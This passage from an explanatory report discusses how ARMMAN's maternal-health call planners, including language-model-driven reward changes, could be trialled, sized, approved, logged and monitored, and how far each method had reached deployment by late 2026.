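Unlike patients in an ordinary drug trial, people on the old and new lists would compete for calls if both lists shared one fixed budget. The trials that Mate and colleagues analyse avoid this by randomly dividing people into equal groups, each with its own policy and budget. To test the triple weight, ARMMAN could use the old weights in one group and the new weights in another, with the same number of calls in each. It should decide beforehand to score both groups under both rewards, because the new list may do better on the new goal and worse on the old one.

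These trials are noisy, partly because many women would get the same treatment under either list. Mate and colleagues' estimator reduces this noise by swapping such women between groups. When they applied it to the pilot trial, the estimated number of drops prevented rose from 622 to 815. Later trials of the same predict-first approach found smaller effects, so even a less noisy estimate from one trial can be a poor forecast.

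Boehmer and colleagues compare the women who got a call with women in the no-call group whom the same list would have picked. They simulated trials based on mMitra data, with 5,000 women per group and 1,000 calls. Their method reduced the margin of error for the effect of one call from 0.67 to 0.22 engaged weeks over a ten-week period.

A margin of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 weeks per woman, which staff can use to estimate how large a trial needs to be. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d weeks at the 5% level, they need to call about 100/d² women and compare them with the same number who get no call. To detect a difference of d weeks between the effects in two groups of women, they need about 200/d² women in each group who get a call and another 200/d² in each group who don't.

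| What the trial should detect | Women with a call | Women without a call |
|---|---|---|
| A call adds 0.4 weeks in one group | 625 | 625 |
| A call adds 0.2 weeks in one group | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| A call adds 0.2 weeks more in one group than in another | 5,000 in each | 5,000 in each |

The pilot trial found an effect of about 0.4 weeks, which was probably optimistic. Small groups are also hard to study. Women with little or no formal education received 5.5% of SAHELI's calls. Unless a new trial deliberately includes more of these women, reaching 625 of them would take more than 11,000 calls, or over 11 weeks of work for ARMMAN's health workers at 1,000 calls a week.

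A separate trial for every new set of weights would therefore be impractical. Boehmer and colleagues point out that one trial can evaluate several policies if staff call everyone in one random group and nobody in another. Software can later find the women a new policy would have picked in each group and compare their results. With 3,000 women in the group that gets calls, the trial would take three weeks of ARMMAN's calls. Its data could also help to judge goals proposed after it ended.

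The results would become less reliable as women's behaviour changed. If staff tried dozens of lists on the same data, the best one would look better than it was, partly through luck. A single round of calls also can't show how a planner performs when it reacts to new information every week.

A short trial may underestimate the effect of calls. When Boehmer and colleagues extended the follow-up of the 9,000-mother trial from 10 to 25 weeks, the margins of error grew, but the effects they could establish with 95% confidence were up to 50% larger. They conclude that the effects of calls seem to be long-lasting. However, a programme that changes its goal every two months can't wait 25 weeks for results.

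### Who can approve a change

The proposals put different people in charge. WHIRL takes instructions from the manager of the service calls, and PRIORITY2REWARD takes them from health workers. In *Towards Foundation-model-based Multiagent System to Accelerate AI for Social Impact*, Zhao, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) imagine a programme manager asking for older mothers to get priority and a language model changing the reward function. They also suggest that a language model could talk to enrolled women in their own languages during the system's design. Funders usually control the budget, and the aid cuts of 2025 showed that they can also influence priorities.

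These people can't all change the same planner independently, because if one health worker raises the weight of the women she serves, women elsewhere lose calls. Verma and colleagues say that the Social Choice Language Model could handle requests from several users, but someone would still have to decide how much each user's request counts. It would be simpler to let anyone, including the women themselves, propose a change and make one named manager responsible for approving it. If a funder requires a minimum level of service for some group, the planner should include that minimum as a constraint, so that a later change of weights can't remove it.

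ARMMAN's staff have already found problems that the planner's total reward did not reveal, such as the calls to low-risk mothers. In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma and colleagues report that testing SAHELI required ARMMAN to be equally involved in checking its outputs. This checking exposed faults, which led to better documentation and tighter test goals. Although this is practical experience and not a formal study of participatory design (in which the people affected help design a system), it is a good reason to involve staff before a new goal takes effect.

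There is much less evidence about what the women want. Behari and colleagues argue for participatory design and for letting women refuse calls, but none of the papers on these methods appears to report asking enrolled women who should get priority. In American lung allocation, the public at least had two weeks to comment on the first revision of the blood-type points.

Jain and colleagues rely on the manager's review of the simulation to catch mistaken instructions. They also want to test WHIRL with more managers in different Indian states. Behari and colleagues add approval by ethics boards and field tests before any use, and expect health experts to monitor how outcomes are distributed among groups and intervene if necessary. Zhao and colleagues want people involved at every stage, with monitoring after deployment to detect changes in behaviour.

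Such monitoring can cover only the characteristics that a programme records. ARMMAN doesn't collect data on caste or religion. That protects the women's privacy, but staff could not tell from the data whether a new goal had moved calls from one religious group to another.

The papers contain little about keeping a record of changes. A useful log would include the original request, the name of the person who approved it, the exact reward function, the transition probabilities and the simulated results. Staff could then restore the previous goal if something went wrong, or find out months later why a group had stopped getting calls. If the planner assigns some calls at random, the log should also record each woman's chance of a call, because off-policy evaluation requires it.

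### Women who lose their calls

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that new rewards may take calls away from women who would otherwise have received them. They justify this by the closer match with the experts' priorities, but propose no compensation. Zhao and colleagues suggest requiring that everyone receive enough help within a certain time. ARMMAN could also let any mother request a call, as it did in the pilot trial. That would help women who know they have a problem, but probably not those who have lost interest in the programme.

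Changing a planner's goal can interrupt some services while people are receiving them. *Optimizing Vital Sign Monitoring in Resource-Constrained Maternal Care* (Boehmer, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner designed for a hospital in Mbarara, Uganda, that handles about 9,000 births a year. The planner decides which mothers should wear a wireless monitor in the 24 hours after giving birth. Every mother must wear one for a minimum time, such as the first two hours. When a new mother needs a monitor and none is free, the planner chooses whose to remove, and staff can't easily give it back to her later.

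If new weights took effect immediately, some mothers could lose their monitors for good in the middle of their care. The hospital could avoid this by keeping the old weights for mothers already wearing a monitor. The change would then take a day to complete, since nobody wears a monitor for longer than that.

At ARMMAN, changing the goal often would mainly make it harder for women to reach the top of the list. A woman can be in mMitra for 80 weeks, so with monthly changes she would go through about 18 goals. She could repeatedly go without help because her group had priority only in months when she was already listening. Staff would also struggle to tell whether any of the goals had worked.

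A minimum period between routine changes, with an exception for emergencies, would reduce both problems. An expiry date, like the one-year limit on the emergency rule for donated lungs, would also help because managers would have to review the goal before extending it.

### What programmes were using by late 2026

SAHELI, the only one of these planners in regular use at ARMMAN, used the default reward function. As far as published accounts show, no health programme has used a learned or machine-written reward to decide who gets help.

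Behari and colleagues state that there was "no actual deployment" of the Decision-Language Model, and WHIRL had not gone beyond simulation either.

The Ugandan planner had also been tested only in simulation when its designers described it in October 2024. They reported results up to four times better than the best simple rule, but the main tests used records of intensive-care patients in Boston. They listed more data collection, ethics reviews and field trials as next steps. The 2026 account of SAHELI mentions the work in Uganda but gives no field results.

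| Method | Furthest documented stage |
|---|---|
| Predict-first index planner, default reward | Regular use at ARMMAN from April 2022 |
| Decision-focused planner, default reward | Field trials at ARMMAN |
| Hand-set weights | Regular use for donated lungs in the United States, simulation for ARMMAN |
| WHIRL | Simulation with ARMMAN data |
| Decision-Language Model, PRIORITY2REWARD and DPO-PRO | Simulation with ARMMAN data |
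| Social Choice Language Model | Simulation with ARMMAN data and invented call effects |
| VORTEX | Simulation with invented mothers |
| Welfare portfolios | Simulation with ARMMAN data |
| PreFeRMAB | Simulation |
| Vital-sign planner for Uganda | Simulation as of October 2024, with field trials planned |
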